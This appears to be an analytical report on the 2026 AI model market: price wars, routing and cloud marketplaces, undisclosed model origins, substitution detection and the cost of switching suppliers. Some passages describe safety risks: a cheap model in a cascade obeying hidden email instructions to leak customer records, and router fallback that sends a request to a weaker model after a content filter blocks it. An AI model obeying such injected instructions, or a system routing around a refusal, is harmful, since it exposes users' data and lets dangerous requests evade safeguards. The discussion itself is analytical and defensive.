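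After spending its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Willison calculates that an engineer with two such tools could still spend $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Uber was therefore still using expensive models, but within a limit. The limit also changes how an employee responds to price. Someone who always spends the full $1,500 gets twice as many tokens from a model that costs half as much, which is a price elasticity of exactly one.

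AI developers responded quickly to complaints about cost. *Better Call Sol the Workhorse* quotes Sam Altman at the launch of GPT-5.6: "we have heard enterprises on their concerns about AI costs". The July price cuts to Luna and Terra came three weeks after the models became generally available, whereas Axios observed that such cuts usually come months after a launch. Axios also said that cheap Chinese models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure to justify their prices. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) points to a chart in OpenAI's announcement that compares models' quality with their cost per task. Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4-Pro in that comparison without its 80% price cut.

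This matches Hirschman's account of voice, since customers complained while cheaper alternatives made it credible that they would leave. But they were asking for lower bills, which a developer can grant without changing how it trains or tests a model.

On 10 August, Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5, keeping the temporary launch price of $2 for input and $10 for output instead of raising it to $3 and $15. OpenAI discounted Sol on 21 August. On 22 September, within hours of each other, Anthropic released a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Prices for all these model lines had fallen by the end of November.

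| Model line | Input / output price in June 2026 | Price by the end of November 2026 | Fall in input price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 90% |
| Claude Haiku | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 90% |
| GPT Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | 60% |
| Claude Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | 20% |
| Claude Fable | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | 20% |

The cheapest models had the largest cuts. When Meta released its small model Muse Ember in November, it also charged $0.10 and $0.50 for shorter prompts, so three developers were selling small models at the same price, as expected under commoditization. Their prices were also now competitive with DeepSeek's. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company's price guide, lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak from September, and twice that at peak times. OpenAI's Luna is cheaper, except for cached input.

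The best open models were becoming less of a bargain. In October the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. The model scored 55 on the latest Artificial Analysis index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. Moonshot charged $2 and $10 for it, the same prices OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol.

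Some prices were due to rise, and others had fallen by less than they seemed to. The launch price of Google's two strongest Gemini 4 models was due to double on 1 December, to $4 and $20. Sonnet 5's input price was a third below that of Sonnet 4.6, but Claude's newer way of splitting text produced 42% more tokens from an English document that Willison tested, so the same text cost only about 5% less. How long a model works on a problem can matter even more. Artificial Analysis spent $8,708 running its tests on Opus 5.5 and $5,324 on GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's list price per token was two and a half times as high.

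### Which work moved

Cheaper tokens did not reduce total spending. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a web-hosting company that also passes customers' requests to AI models. By October 2026, its customers were paying 43% as much per token as in April but spending more overall, so their token use must have grown more than 2.3 times. Woolf attributes the increased spending to models improving faster than they were getting cheaper.

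Buyers switched models easily for routine work. Willison moved a demonstration website from one of Google's cheapest models to Luna when OpenAI cut Luna's price. He quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who recalls that before Fable there was little point in trying to save money, since a better model would soon arrive at the same price or less. Breunig says Fable was so good and so expensive that developers "started to think about what work went where". OpenAI also recommends that customers divide work between models, using Sol to plan a piece of software and Luna to write and test the parts that are already well specified.

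Buyers kept paying for strong models where they thought the work needed them. Salesforce expected to spend $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, when DeepSeek was selling tokens for a small fraction of Anthropic's price. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, describes businesses shifting towards cheaper models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Much of that shift can happen within one developer's range. A company that moves its simple tasks from Fable to Haiku pays Anthropic less for each task but remains a customer and can still complain to Anthropic about safety.

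It is hard to tell how much of any shift was due to price alone. R1 was both new and cheap at launch. DeepSeek's price cut in September 2025 came with a new model, and its increase in August 2026 came with the improved official version of V4-Pro. The 75% discount began so soon after V4-Pro's launch that there was almost no full-price period for comparison, and making the discount permanent did not change what anyone paid. The GPT-5.6 promotion is better evidence because the price of one of the three models stayed the same.

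Researchers could still use DeepSeek's August price increase as a test by comparing its sales of V4-Pro before and after 16 August with those of inference providers that kept their prices unchanged. They would need to account for any provider still running the older version. OpenRouter's overall market shares would be a poor substitute, because by October Woolf thought people went to OpenRouter specifically for open-weight models.

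### Whether developers cut safety work

There is no public evidence that any developer reduced its safety testing, staff or safeguards in response to these price cuts. But developers rarely publish their safety budgets, so a modest reduction could go unnoticed.

The only direct evidence points the other way. Nolan reports that Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less to run than Opus 5, and that Anthropic described the model's alignment testing, which checks whether it behaves as intended, as the company's most rigorous so far. Outside groups also evaluated the model, and it came with the level of safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and AI development that Anthropic had previously reserved for Fable 5.1. But this is Anthropic's own account, and it covers testing, not spending. Anthropic also rated Opus 5.5 as equal to Fable 5.1 in performance, so it may have needed those safeguards whatever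 its price.

The timing of Anthropic's other decisions does not suggest a simple link either. In February 2026, before DeepSeek's V4 discount and the summer price war, it loosened its pledge to pause development. In November, after five months of falling prices, it delayed training its next model.

A price cut need not reduce the money available for safety if running costs also fall. Suppose a developer charges $100 for work that costs it $40 to run. If it halves both figures, it keeps $30 instead of $60 and has to sell twice as much to have the same amount left for research, safety and profit. Use on Vercel more than doubled. OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute their cuts to more efficient systems. OpenAI says it reduced the cost of running Sol by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient, but these gains are much smaller than Luna's price cut. OpenAI also cites years of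 earlier improvements, but it may have accepted a thinner margin on Luna. Kharazian thinks the price war is reducing both companies' ability to profit from their models. If so, safety budgets could come under pressure later, when investors expect a return.

Competition can also affect how developers use scarce computing power. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was unsure it had the capacity to serve everyone. In July it kept the model in its more expensive plans. Willison attributed this mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free the chips. Less training might slow the race for stronger models, but the shortage could also leave less computing power for safety research.

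Meta has put a price on one protection for buyers, the privacy of their data. It charges $1.25 per million input tokens for its Muse Spark 1.2 model, or $0.10 (92% less) if the customer lets Meta use their data to improve its products.

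## How routers and cloud marketplaces choose among models

A company can let software choose which model it uses. A price cut or a safety failure then changes what the company buys only if the software accounts for it. Some routers choose only which provider runs a given model, so the developer stays the same. Safety work can gain or lose a developer business through routing only when the router chooses between different models.

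### Choosing between sellers of one model

According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* documentation, the router by default first sets aside sellers that had significant outages in the last 30 seconds. It then picks at random among the cheapest of the rest, weighting each by one divided by the square of its price. If three reliable sellers charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so they get about 73%, 18% and 8% of the requests.

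This formula shifts requests toward cheaper sellers even if no customer reacts to price. A small seller that raises its price by 10% divides its weight by 1.1², or 1.21, and loses about 17% of the requests it would have received. That is an elasticity of about two. Economists measured a lower elasticity, 1.1, across OpenRouter's sellers, perhaps because many customers choose a seller themselves.

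OpenRouter uses a different default for requests that involve tools, which are other software the model can call, for instance to search a database. It ranks sellers by speed, success rate in calling tools and its own benchmark data, and customers who prefer the cheapest seller have to ask for it. A router operator can thus put quality ahead of price, at least where it has measured quality.

Customers can also set a maximum price, a minimum speed, a list of sellers to use or avoid, and a rule against sellers that store data. OpenRouter lists no such setting for safety. The data rule protects the buyer's secrets, but it also excludes any seller that keeps prompts to look for misuse, as Anthropic does by default with Fable. A rule that protects buyers can therefore put sellers at a disadvantage for trying to protect other people.

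### Choosing between models

One way to choose between models is a cascade, which sends each request to a cheap model first. Software judges the answer and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer looks inadequate. Chen, Zaharia and Zou popularised this design in 2023 with FrugalGPT, which matched GPT-4 on some tests at up to 98% lower cost.

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per request, a strong one costs 12 cents, and the cheap model's answer is good enough 70% of the time. If a router tries the cheap model first and uses the strong one only when that answer isn't good enough, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.6 cents per request. That is 62% less than using the strong model for everything, and the strong model's developer loses 70% of the requests.

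In a cascade, the cheap model's weaknesses matter for every request, even those the strong model ends up answering. If an email contains hidden instructions and the cheap model obeys them by sending out customer records, the strong model's better defences cannot prevent the leak.

A predictive router avoids this by choosing a model based on the request, before any model has answered. RouteLLM, a 2024 project, trained routers on people's votes between pairs of answers and in some tests more than halved costs without lowering quality. OpenRouter's Auto Router chooses based on the request's complexity, the type of task and each model's capabilities. With its Pareto Router for programming, the customer sets a minimum coding score between 0 and 1, and the router uses rankings from Artificial Analysis to pick a model that meets it. A router could apply a minimum safety score in the same way if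 someone supplied safety rankings.

The simplest routers apply fixed rules by task, such as sending translation to one model and legal work to another. LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to many models, offers a rule-based router that sorts requests by complexity and another router that sorts them by meaning. It also lets companies set budgets and give teams different routing settings. Fixed rules may waste money on easy requests, but a company can check them in advance. It could require that anything containing customer records go to a model that has passed its security review.

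Researchers usually judge routers on quality and cost. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten methods, including FrugalGPT, RouteLLM and OpenRouter's router, on tasks such as mathematics and programming. It has one setting that aims for the best performance and another that balances performance against cost. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines routers that too often send work to strong models when a cheaper one would do. That bias helps developers with expensive models, whether or not those models are safer. As engineers correct it, more work will go to cheap models. Safety will affect the choice only if the quality test also catches unsafe answers.

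A router can also take business away from a developer because the developer's safeguards worked. OpenRouter lets customers list several models in order of preference. If the first returns an error, which can include a content filter's block, the router tries the next and charges for whichever model answers. One example in its documentation lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and MythoMax, a small open-weight model, second. This fallback helps a novelist whose harmless scene sets off a filter, but it works equally well for someone who wants dangerous help. An ordinary written refusal is not an error, so it should not trigger the switch.

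### Putting safety into the rule

Suppose a company's router picks the model with the highest score under this rule:

score = quality − 0.01 × cost

Quality is the share of requests that a model answers acceptably, and cost is the price in dollars of 100 requests. Model A has the highest quality and the highest cost of three models, but model B is chosen because its quality is nearly as high at less than half the cost.

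The company then tests how easily attackers can hijack each model and subtracts a risk score from each total.

| Model | Quality | Cost | Score | Risk | Score after subtracting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | $10.00 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90 | $4.00 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.80 | $0.50 | 0.795 | 0.10 | 0.695 |

A now wins, although no price has changed and A is no safer than before. A's safety gives it no advantage until the company measures risk and includes it in the rule. The weight given to risk also matters. If the company subtracted only half of each risk score, B would win again, with 0.825 to A's 0.81.

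Because this rule subtracts risk, it puts a price on safety, with a difference of 0.05 in risk worth $5 per 100 requests. B could win back the work by cutting its price from $4 to just under $3, but C could not win it even if it were free. A would lose the work if it charged more than $11.

An approved-model list excludes models above a risk limit, regardless of price. If the limit is a risk score of 0.05, only A qualifies. If it is 0.08, both models qualify, and the original rule picks B because it is cheaper. A then gains nothing from being safer than the limit requires. A company that wants to exclude dangerous models and still reward further safety improvements can apply the list first, then subtract risk from the remaining models' scores.

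Lists of approved models also need upkeep. OpenRouter lets a customer restrict its Auto Router to particular models or to everything from one developer, but the second option includes models the customer has never tested. OpenRouter also offers names that always point to the newest version in a family. A company that tested Claude Opus 4.7 but requests the latest Opus will move to the next version the day it arrives, before repeating its tests.

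Third-party safety is harder to include. Testing a model's answers cannot show whether its developer investigates suspicious users or would delay a dangerous release. A company could score the developer separately, but it has little financial reason to give that score much weight. In the earlier example, a misuse safeguard was worth $500 a month to a company, or 0.5% of its $100,000 monthly bill. The same share of model A's $10 cost is 5 cents, which would change A's score by 0.0005.

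### What the cloud marketplaces add

A large company may settle much of the choice of models earlier, when it decides which ones its employees can use through its cloud supplier. Amazon sells models through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry and Google through Model Garden. Administrators can restrict which models employees use, so a security team can enforce a list of approved models.

The cloud companies also sell filters that check prompts and answers for harmful content, hijacking attempts or personal data. Customers can use them with models from different developers, so buying safety depends less on choosing a safe developer. Suppose a filter costs $1 per 100 requests and lowers model B's risk score from 0.07 to 0.03. B's score rises to 0.82, ahead of A's 0.80. (Adding the filter to A would raise its score to at most 0.81, because the filter's price subtracts 0.01 and the lower risk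 adds at most 0.02.) The customer is now reasonably well protected, but its money goes to the less careful developer and the cloud company.

Cloud contracts also affect the choice. Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud company in return for discounts, and models from its catalogue generally count towards that minimum. Suppose a company has promised to spend $2 million this year but expects to need only $1.7 million of services. It must pay the other $300,000 anyway, so it can buy $250,000 of model use from the catalogue at no extra cost. Spending the same amount directly with a developer would be a new expense, so a safer model outside the catalogue would have to be worth $250,000 more to the company than the one inside it.

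This advantage gives one developer little edge over another when the marketplace sells both. Amazon sells both Claude and OpenAI's models, so a company with an Amazon spending commitment can switch between them and still use that commitment. The company is tied to Amazon, but it can still threaten to drop either developer. A small developer with strong safeguards but no cloud partner is at a greater disadvantage.

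### Whether intermediaries could press developers

Cloud companies and router operators could solve some problems that their customers cannot solve alone. Suppose a thorough test for hijacking costs $30,000 per model. If 1,000 companies each tested the same model, they would spend $30 million, but an intermediary could test it once and share the result for $30 per customer. Intermediaries also control the default settings. If a router operator added a risk penalty to its standard rule, it could shift the purchases of thousands of customers who would never have changed the setting themselves. Developers of the penalized models would notice the lost revenue, and the operator could explain why it happened.

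In 2025 Microsoft added safety to the rankings in its model catalogue, which already compared models on quality, cost and speed. Customers can now see a safety result while choosing a model, but they can still ignore it. A cloud company could go further by refusing to list a model until its developer publishes independent test results, or by requiring developers to report security incidents.

Cloud companies have commercial reasons not to set strict conditions for listing models. They compete on the range of models they offer, and both Microsoft and Amazon made DeepSeek's R1 available within two weeks of its release. If only one of them refused to list a popular model, customers could buy it from another, and might buy their storage and computing there too. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. An investor has private access to management and may not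 want to reduce the value of its shares by publicly criticising a developer's safety.

OpenRouter earns a percentage of what its customers spend, so it has no direct interest in sending them to the cheapest model. But it does need to keep them, and if it adopted a default that raised bills by 5% to reward third-party safety, customers could change the setting or move to a rival router. Competition among routers would then recreate the free-rider problem that exists among buyers. A default that reduced leaks and hijacking would be easier to sustain, because customers would get something for the extra cost.

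### When customers cannot see the model

A buyer cannot apply a list of approved models if the seller conceals which model its product uses. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in China. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn discovered this within hours by intercepting the software's traffic and finding "kimi-k2p5" in the model's internal name. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model, and it quickly blocked it again.

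Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have disclosed it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5 partly for its coding knowledge, trained it further on a large amount of code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing. Cursor used the same base model for Composer 2.5 in May.

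Composer 2 may be as safe as its competitors, since Cursor's training changed the model a good deal. But a customer with a rule against Chinese models could have broken it without knowing, and a customer worried about Moonshot's safety testing had no reason to ask about it. Without Fynn's discovery, neither could have complained or switched products over the issue.

People who use AI through another company's product are further still from the developer. In November 2026, after a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and a House committee focused on China warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises their findings on three American companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the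 United States. One of these models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day.

A guest who distrusted Alibaba's Qwen could stop using Airbnb, but Alibaba would lose no revenue, because Airbnb has not paid any Chinese developer for its models. If Airbnb switched to another model, Alibaba would lose only reputation and influence.

### Testing for model substitution

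Some sellers may deliver a different model from the one they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a seller might use a smaller model from the same family, a modified version or an unrelated model while charging for the original. The buyer would not get the safety training it had paid for, and the developer that did that training would lose the sale without knowing it.

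The clearest evidence comes from unofficial resellers, which offer access to models at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services and tested three popular ones. They checked whether 24 endpoints provided the models advertised by comparing the endpoints' answers with the known patterns, or fingerprints, of different models. Eleven of the 24 (46%) failed, and another three differed substantially from the official version.

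The resellers' models also performed and behaved differently from the official ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. Scores for harmful answers ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high. A buyer who chose a model for its safeguards could therefore get much weaker ones, and might blame the official developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not test documented channels such as OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, so the failure rate they found does not apply to those channels.

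Buyers can run some checks themselves. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) developed a method in which the buyer repeatedly asks a seller's model for random numbers or strings. Language models are poor at randomness, and each shows its own patterns, such as favouring certain digits. The method learns these patterns from a trusted source, then looks for answers that do not fit them.

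It can also estimate how many requests a seller diverts to a cheaper model. Let α be the share of the genuine model's answers that look unusual, q the share for the substitute, and f the share in the seller's answers. The estimated share of diverted requests is

(f − α) / (q − α).

If 5% of the genuine model's answers, 65% of the substitute's and 23% of the seller's look unusual, then the seller is diverting about (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 30% of requests to the substitute. In tests with models from OpenRouter, the method detected a diversion of that size 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in about 2% of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models whose answers were different enough to tell apart.

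The same researchers compared pairs of companies selling nominally the same model, and could tell the sellers apart in 14 of 15 cases. They attribute this to technical differences, such as storing the model's parameters at lower precision to save computing, rather than to the sellers running different models. The results of a safety test on one seller's version may therefore not hold exactly for another's.

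Honest variation of this kind makes fraud harder to prove. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that sellers also choose their own standing instructions and randomness settings, usually without documenting them. A dishonest seller can hide behind this variation by sending only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, so that most answers are unaffected. *API-TAIL* looks for such substitution by comparing the seller's text with the predictions of the buyer's own copy of the model. This works only for open-weight models, because buyers can't run their own copy of a closed one.

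### The AI bill of materials

Governments have proposed using software bills of materials, which list a program's components, as a more direct way to find out what is inside an AI product. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that these lists should include AI models. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on what a bill of materials for AI should contain.

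Under the guidance, a bill of materials should list each model's name, version, producer, known limitations and lineage, including any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned. Producers include companies involved in the original training and those that adapted the model later. A bill of materials for Composer 2 would therefore have named both Cursor and Moonshot, and a customer could have checked them against its approved-model list before signing a contract.

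The list would be less useful for a product that relies on a router. The list could name every model the router might choose, but a customer would also need a log of individual requests to learn which model handled its records. OpenRouter reports the chosen model with each answer, so an app that uses OpenRouter could pass this on to its customers.

Buyers would also have to trust the list. The guidance includes a hash, a short code calculated from a model's file that changes if the file does. A company that downloads an open-weight model can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. A company that uses an API never receives the file, so it would still need tests like the random-number method to detect a substitute.

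The House investigation recommends an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from. The Trump administration is considering a narrower rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule is meant to discourage that use without banning it. It would have exposed Composer 2's origins, but buyers would learn nothing from it about American developers' safety practices.

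Buyers can ask for a bill of materials even if no law requires one. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) expects such requests to become more common in sales to large companies and governments. A seller has little reason to refuse a customer that will otherwise buy elsewhere, and after preparing the list for one customer, it can give the same list to the rest at almost no cost.

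## How hard it is for a company to change AI supplier

A company may learn from a bill of materials that its product contains a model it does not trust. Replacing a model costs $120,000 in several of the earlier examples. In practice, replacing one can take anywhere from almost no work to months of it, depending mainly on what the company has built around the model.

### What has to be redone

Engineers can often swap one model for another by editing a line of code, but checking and repairing everything that relied on the old model's behaviour takes more work.

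Staff usually adjust their prompts over months as they notice a model's mistakes. A new model makes different mistakes, so some of these instructions stop being useful and new ones are needed. The company has to run its tests again, or write some if it never had any. If the model uses tools, such as a calendar or a customer database, engineers may have to rewrite the connections, because AI suppliers use different formats. The company also has to repeat any fine-tuning, which is extra training on its own examples. It may need to export and convert stored context, such as past conversations and an assistant's notes about its users.

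The security team also has to approve the new supplier, and lawyers have to negotiate a contract. Employees have to learn what the new model does well and rewrite their saved prompts.

| What must be redone | New version from the same developer | Model from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Some | Most |
| Tests | All | All |
| Tool connections | Few | Some or all |
| Fine-tuning | All | All |
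| Stored context | Little | Export and convert |
| Security approval | Short review | Full review |
| Contract | Nothing | New contract, unless a cloud marketplace sells both models |
| Staff habits | Few | Some |

A company that changes supplier over safety must also find out whether the new supplier is safer. At the price given earlier of $30,000 for a thorough hijacking test, comparing two candidates would add $60,000 to the cost of switching.

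Companies that sell other business software can also make it harder to change AI supplier. Many large companies run their finances and supply chains on SAP's software. CIO Dive reports that in May 2026 the research firm Forrester warned about new SAP rules that restrict how other companies' AI agents can connect to its systems. SAP also made its own tool for building agents free until the end of the year, and Forrester expects customers to pay for their use of it in 2027. A customer that builds its agents with SAP's tool could find it hard to change AI supplier even if the model were easy to replace.

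### What happens to prompts in a move

Researchers have measured one part of the switching cost fairly directly, by tuning a prompt for one model, giving it unchanged to another, and comparing the results. A prompt tuned for one model is generally not the best one for another, a problem some researchers call "model drifting". *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier work on this problem. A 2024 study found that the best templates did not carry over even between models of the same family.

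The loss varies widely. *PMPO* (2025), which presents a method for improving prompts automatically, includes a test on navigation puzzles. The table shows the share of puzzles that three small models solved with a prompt tuned for them and with prompts tuned for two larger Qwen models.

| Model solving the puzzles | With its own prompt | With the prompt for Qwen2.5 14B | With the prompt for Qwen2.5 32B |
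|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 58.0% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 77.2% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 85.2% | 86.0% |

The DeepSeek model lost almost 19 percentage points with the prompt for the largest model, while Llama gained six. These models are much smaller than the ones most companies pay for, and small models are worse at following long instructions.

Tests on stronger models have found smaller effects. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks, then tested them on GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The tuned prompts usually beat the simple starting prompts on those models too, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%.

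*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took system prompts, the standing instructions that apply to every request, that had been tuned for one model and tried them on others in a 400-question reasoning test. The borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by only 1.4% on average, compared with the same model without them, but changed about one answer in ten. A company that checked only the average would see almost no difference, even though some requests that used to work would now fail.

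Some prompts stop working when a company switches to another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in a prompt to the minimum that one model needed, then tested the shortened prompt on five other models. The version made for Google's Gemma 2 9B worked about 97% of the time on the others, while the version made for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five. A company that has trimmed its prompts to save tokens may therefore have made them harder to move to another model.

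Engineers can still use the old prompt as a starting point. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) treats migration as a search for the prompt that works best on the new model among those that stay close to the old prompt. Software can do much of this rewriting if the company has good tests for each attempt. Without them, neither people nor software can tell whether a new prompt is better, so a company that keeps its tests up to date has already done part of the work of switching.

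Changing models can also affect safety. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents followed their rules after researchers pressured them. Agents running on Gemma complied 97.1% of the time, those on DeepSeek 94.5%, and those on GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, 93.8%. Switching from Gemma to GLM would more than double the rate of broken rules, from 2.9% to 6.2%, even if the stored instructions stayed the same.

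### Why agents are harder to move

A company that uses a model to sort customers' emails into six categories can test another model in an afternoon by running 1,000 old emails through both and comparing the answers. The model handles each email separately, so a mistake affects only one, and no other software depends on how the model reached its answer. If the results are good enough, the company can switch the same day.

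Now suppose the company has an agent that handles refunds. The agent reads the customer's email, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, makes the payment and writes a reply. This may take 20 steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If the old model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, the agent completes 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its tasks. With a new model that is 1.4% less accurate at each step, or right 97.6% of the time, it completes only about 62%. The same decline would be hard to notice in the email sorter. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the difference would often be smaller.

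The refund agent is also harder to test. The company needs a realistic copy of its order system, because an agent tested on the live system could pay out real money by mistake. Two models may reach an acceptable result by different routes, so comparing their outputs word for word is not enough. The security team also has to review the agent's permissions, since an attacker who hijacked it could issue refunds.

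Some companies reduce these costs with a gateway, a layer of software between their applications and the models. Anil Pradeep Kumara, head of AI and data at Sri Lanka Telecom, describes one in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*. His company had to keep reworking its systems when large cloud companies updated their models, so it built a gateway that lets it change models with little effect on its applications. Even with a gateway, a company still has to test how each new model behaves.

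Large customers can sometimes switch quickly. Replit changed its code within hours when it moved a contract worth over $100 million a year to OpenAI. But Replit is a software company, and a hospital or an insurer with fewer engineers and stricter rules could take far longer to move a much smaller contract.

### How many models companies use

The best records of what companies do come from Microsoft Azure. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure's business customers using more than one model a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025.

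In June 2025, most companies with several models still sent over 90% of their usage to one, although a substantial minority sent at least 15% to a second. The researchers think most companies were experimenting with other models rather than dividing their work among several.

These figures reveal little about whether companies could leave a developer. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a company that used a large OpenAI model for hard questions and a small one for easy questions counted as multihoming. It had no second developer to turn to. The records also miss companies that used one OpenAI model on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere. (Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and a third is affiliated with Amazon.)

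OpenRouter's customers can switch developers far more easily, but many stayed with the same one when they upgraded. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. The release of Claude 4 Sonnet had a similar effect, although many customers kept using the older version. Switching on OpenRouter doesn't require a new contract or connection, so those obstacles can't explain why these customers stayed. They may have preferred Claude's work or wanted to keep prompts they had tuned for it.

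### DoorDash and Airbnb

A congressional investigation provides a rare estimate of switching time from a company that had to account for its models one by one. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that two House committees wanted to know how American companies acquire Chinese open-weight models, where the models and their training data come from, and whether US policy leaves companies with a choice between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

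The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

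DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so the six months would go to technical work and internal approvals. If three engineers who each cost $20,000 a month worked on the replacement full time for those six months, it would cost $360,000, three times that $120,000 figure. Switching most of DoorDash's other uses would cost close to nothing. A single switching cost for a whole company can therefore be misleading. DoorDash could follow through within days on a threat to move its simple tasks, but not on a threat to move the embedded one.

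The six-month figure is a forecast, not a measurement from a completed move. DoorDash also had a reason to reassure lawmakers that it did not depend on China, so it may have been optimistic about which uses it could drop quickly.

Airbnb uses one customised Qwen model to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, and another to run the assistant that talks to guests and hosts. The summaries are probably easier to move to a new model, because Airbnb could test it on old cases and have staff compare the results. The assistant deals with customers directly, so Airbnb would need to test whole conversations, including how the new model behaves when a guest is angry or tries to trick it.

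The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compare the spread of these models to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to "rip and replace". They argue that AI models are harder to trace than equipment on a cell tower and can take months to replace. DoorDash's account supports this for one model, but most of the company's uses look much easier to change than the equipment in a national telephone network. The committees also want the federal government to support American open-weight models, and the case for that support is stronger if the risk of dependence is serious.

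The committees also warn that some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Either change could prevent DoorDash or Airbnb from getting a better version, but they could still use the copies they already have.

### What executives say about switching

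Executives' answers about how hard it would be to change AI supplier vary widely with the question asked. The IBM institute and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives, and 71% said it would be difficult to change their main AI vendor or model today. According to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, the survey covered 16 countries and 17 industries and ran from February to April 2026.

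In Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, a survey of 500 executives at large US companies, 89% thought they could change AI vendor within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day.

Both results could be accurate, since a four-week project can still be difficult. But people who had tried to move were less positive. In IBM's survey, 75% of the executives who had changed AI vendor or tried to in the past two years found it difficult. They blamed moving data, retesting models, meeting compliance requirements and untangling technical dependencies. In Zapier's survey, 66% had tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those said the move had failed or had taken much more effort than they expected.

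Zapier's figures also suggest that a bad experience does not always make executives more cautious. If 58% of the 66% had trouble, that is about 38% of everyone surveyed. Only 11% of respondents did not expect to finish a move within four weeks, so at least 27% had been through a difficult or failed move and still thought they could complete one in that time. Some may have built better systems since, but others are probably underestimating the work. A company that underestimates it may threaten to leave when it can't, and a supplier that knows the company's systems well may realise this.

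IBM and Zapier both profit from worries about lock-in. IBM sells software for controlling AI systems across several suppliers, and its report promotes such a product. Zapier sells a service that connects business software to whichever AI model the customer chooses. Neither survey included a question about why executives might want to leave a supplier, so we can't tell from the answers how many would leave over safety.

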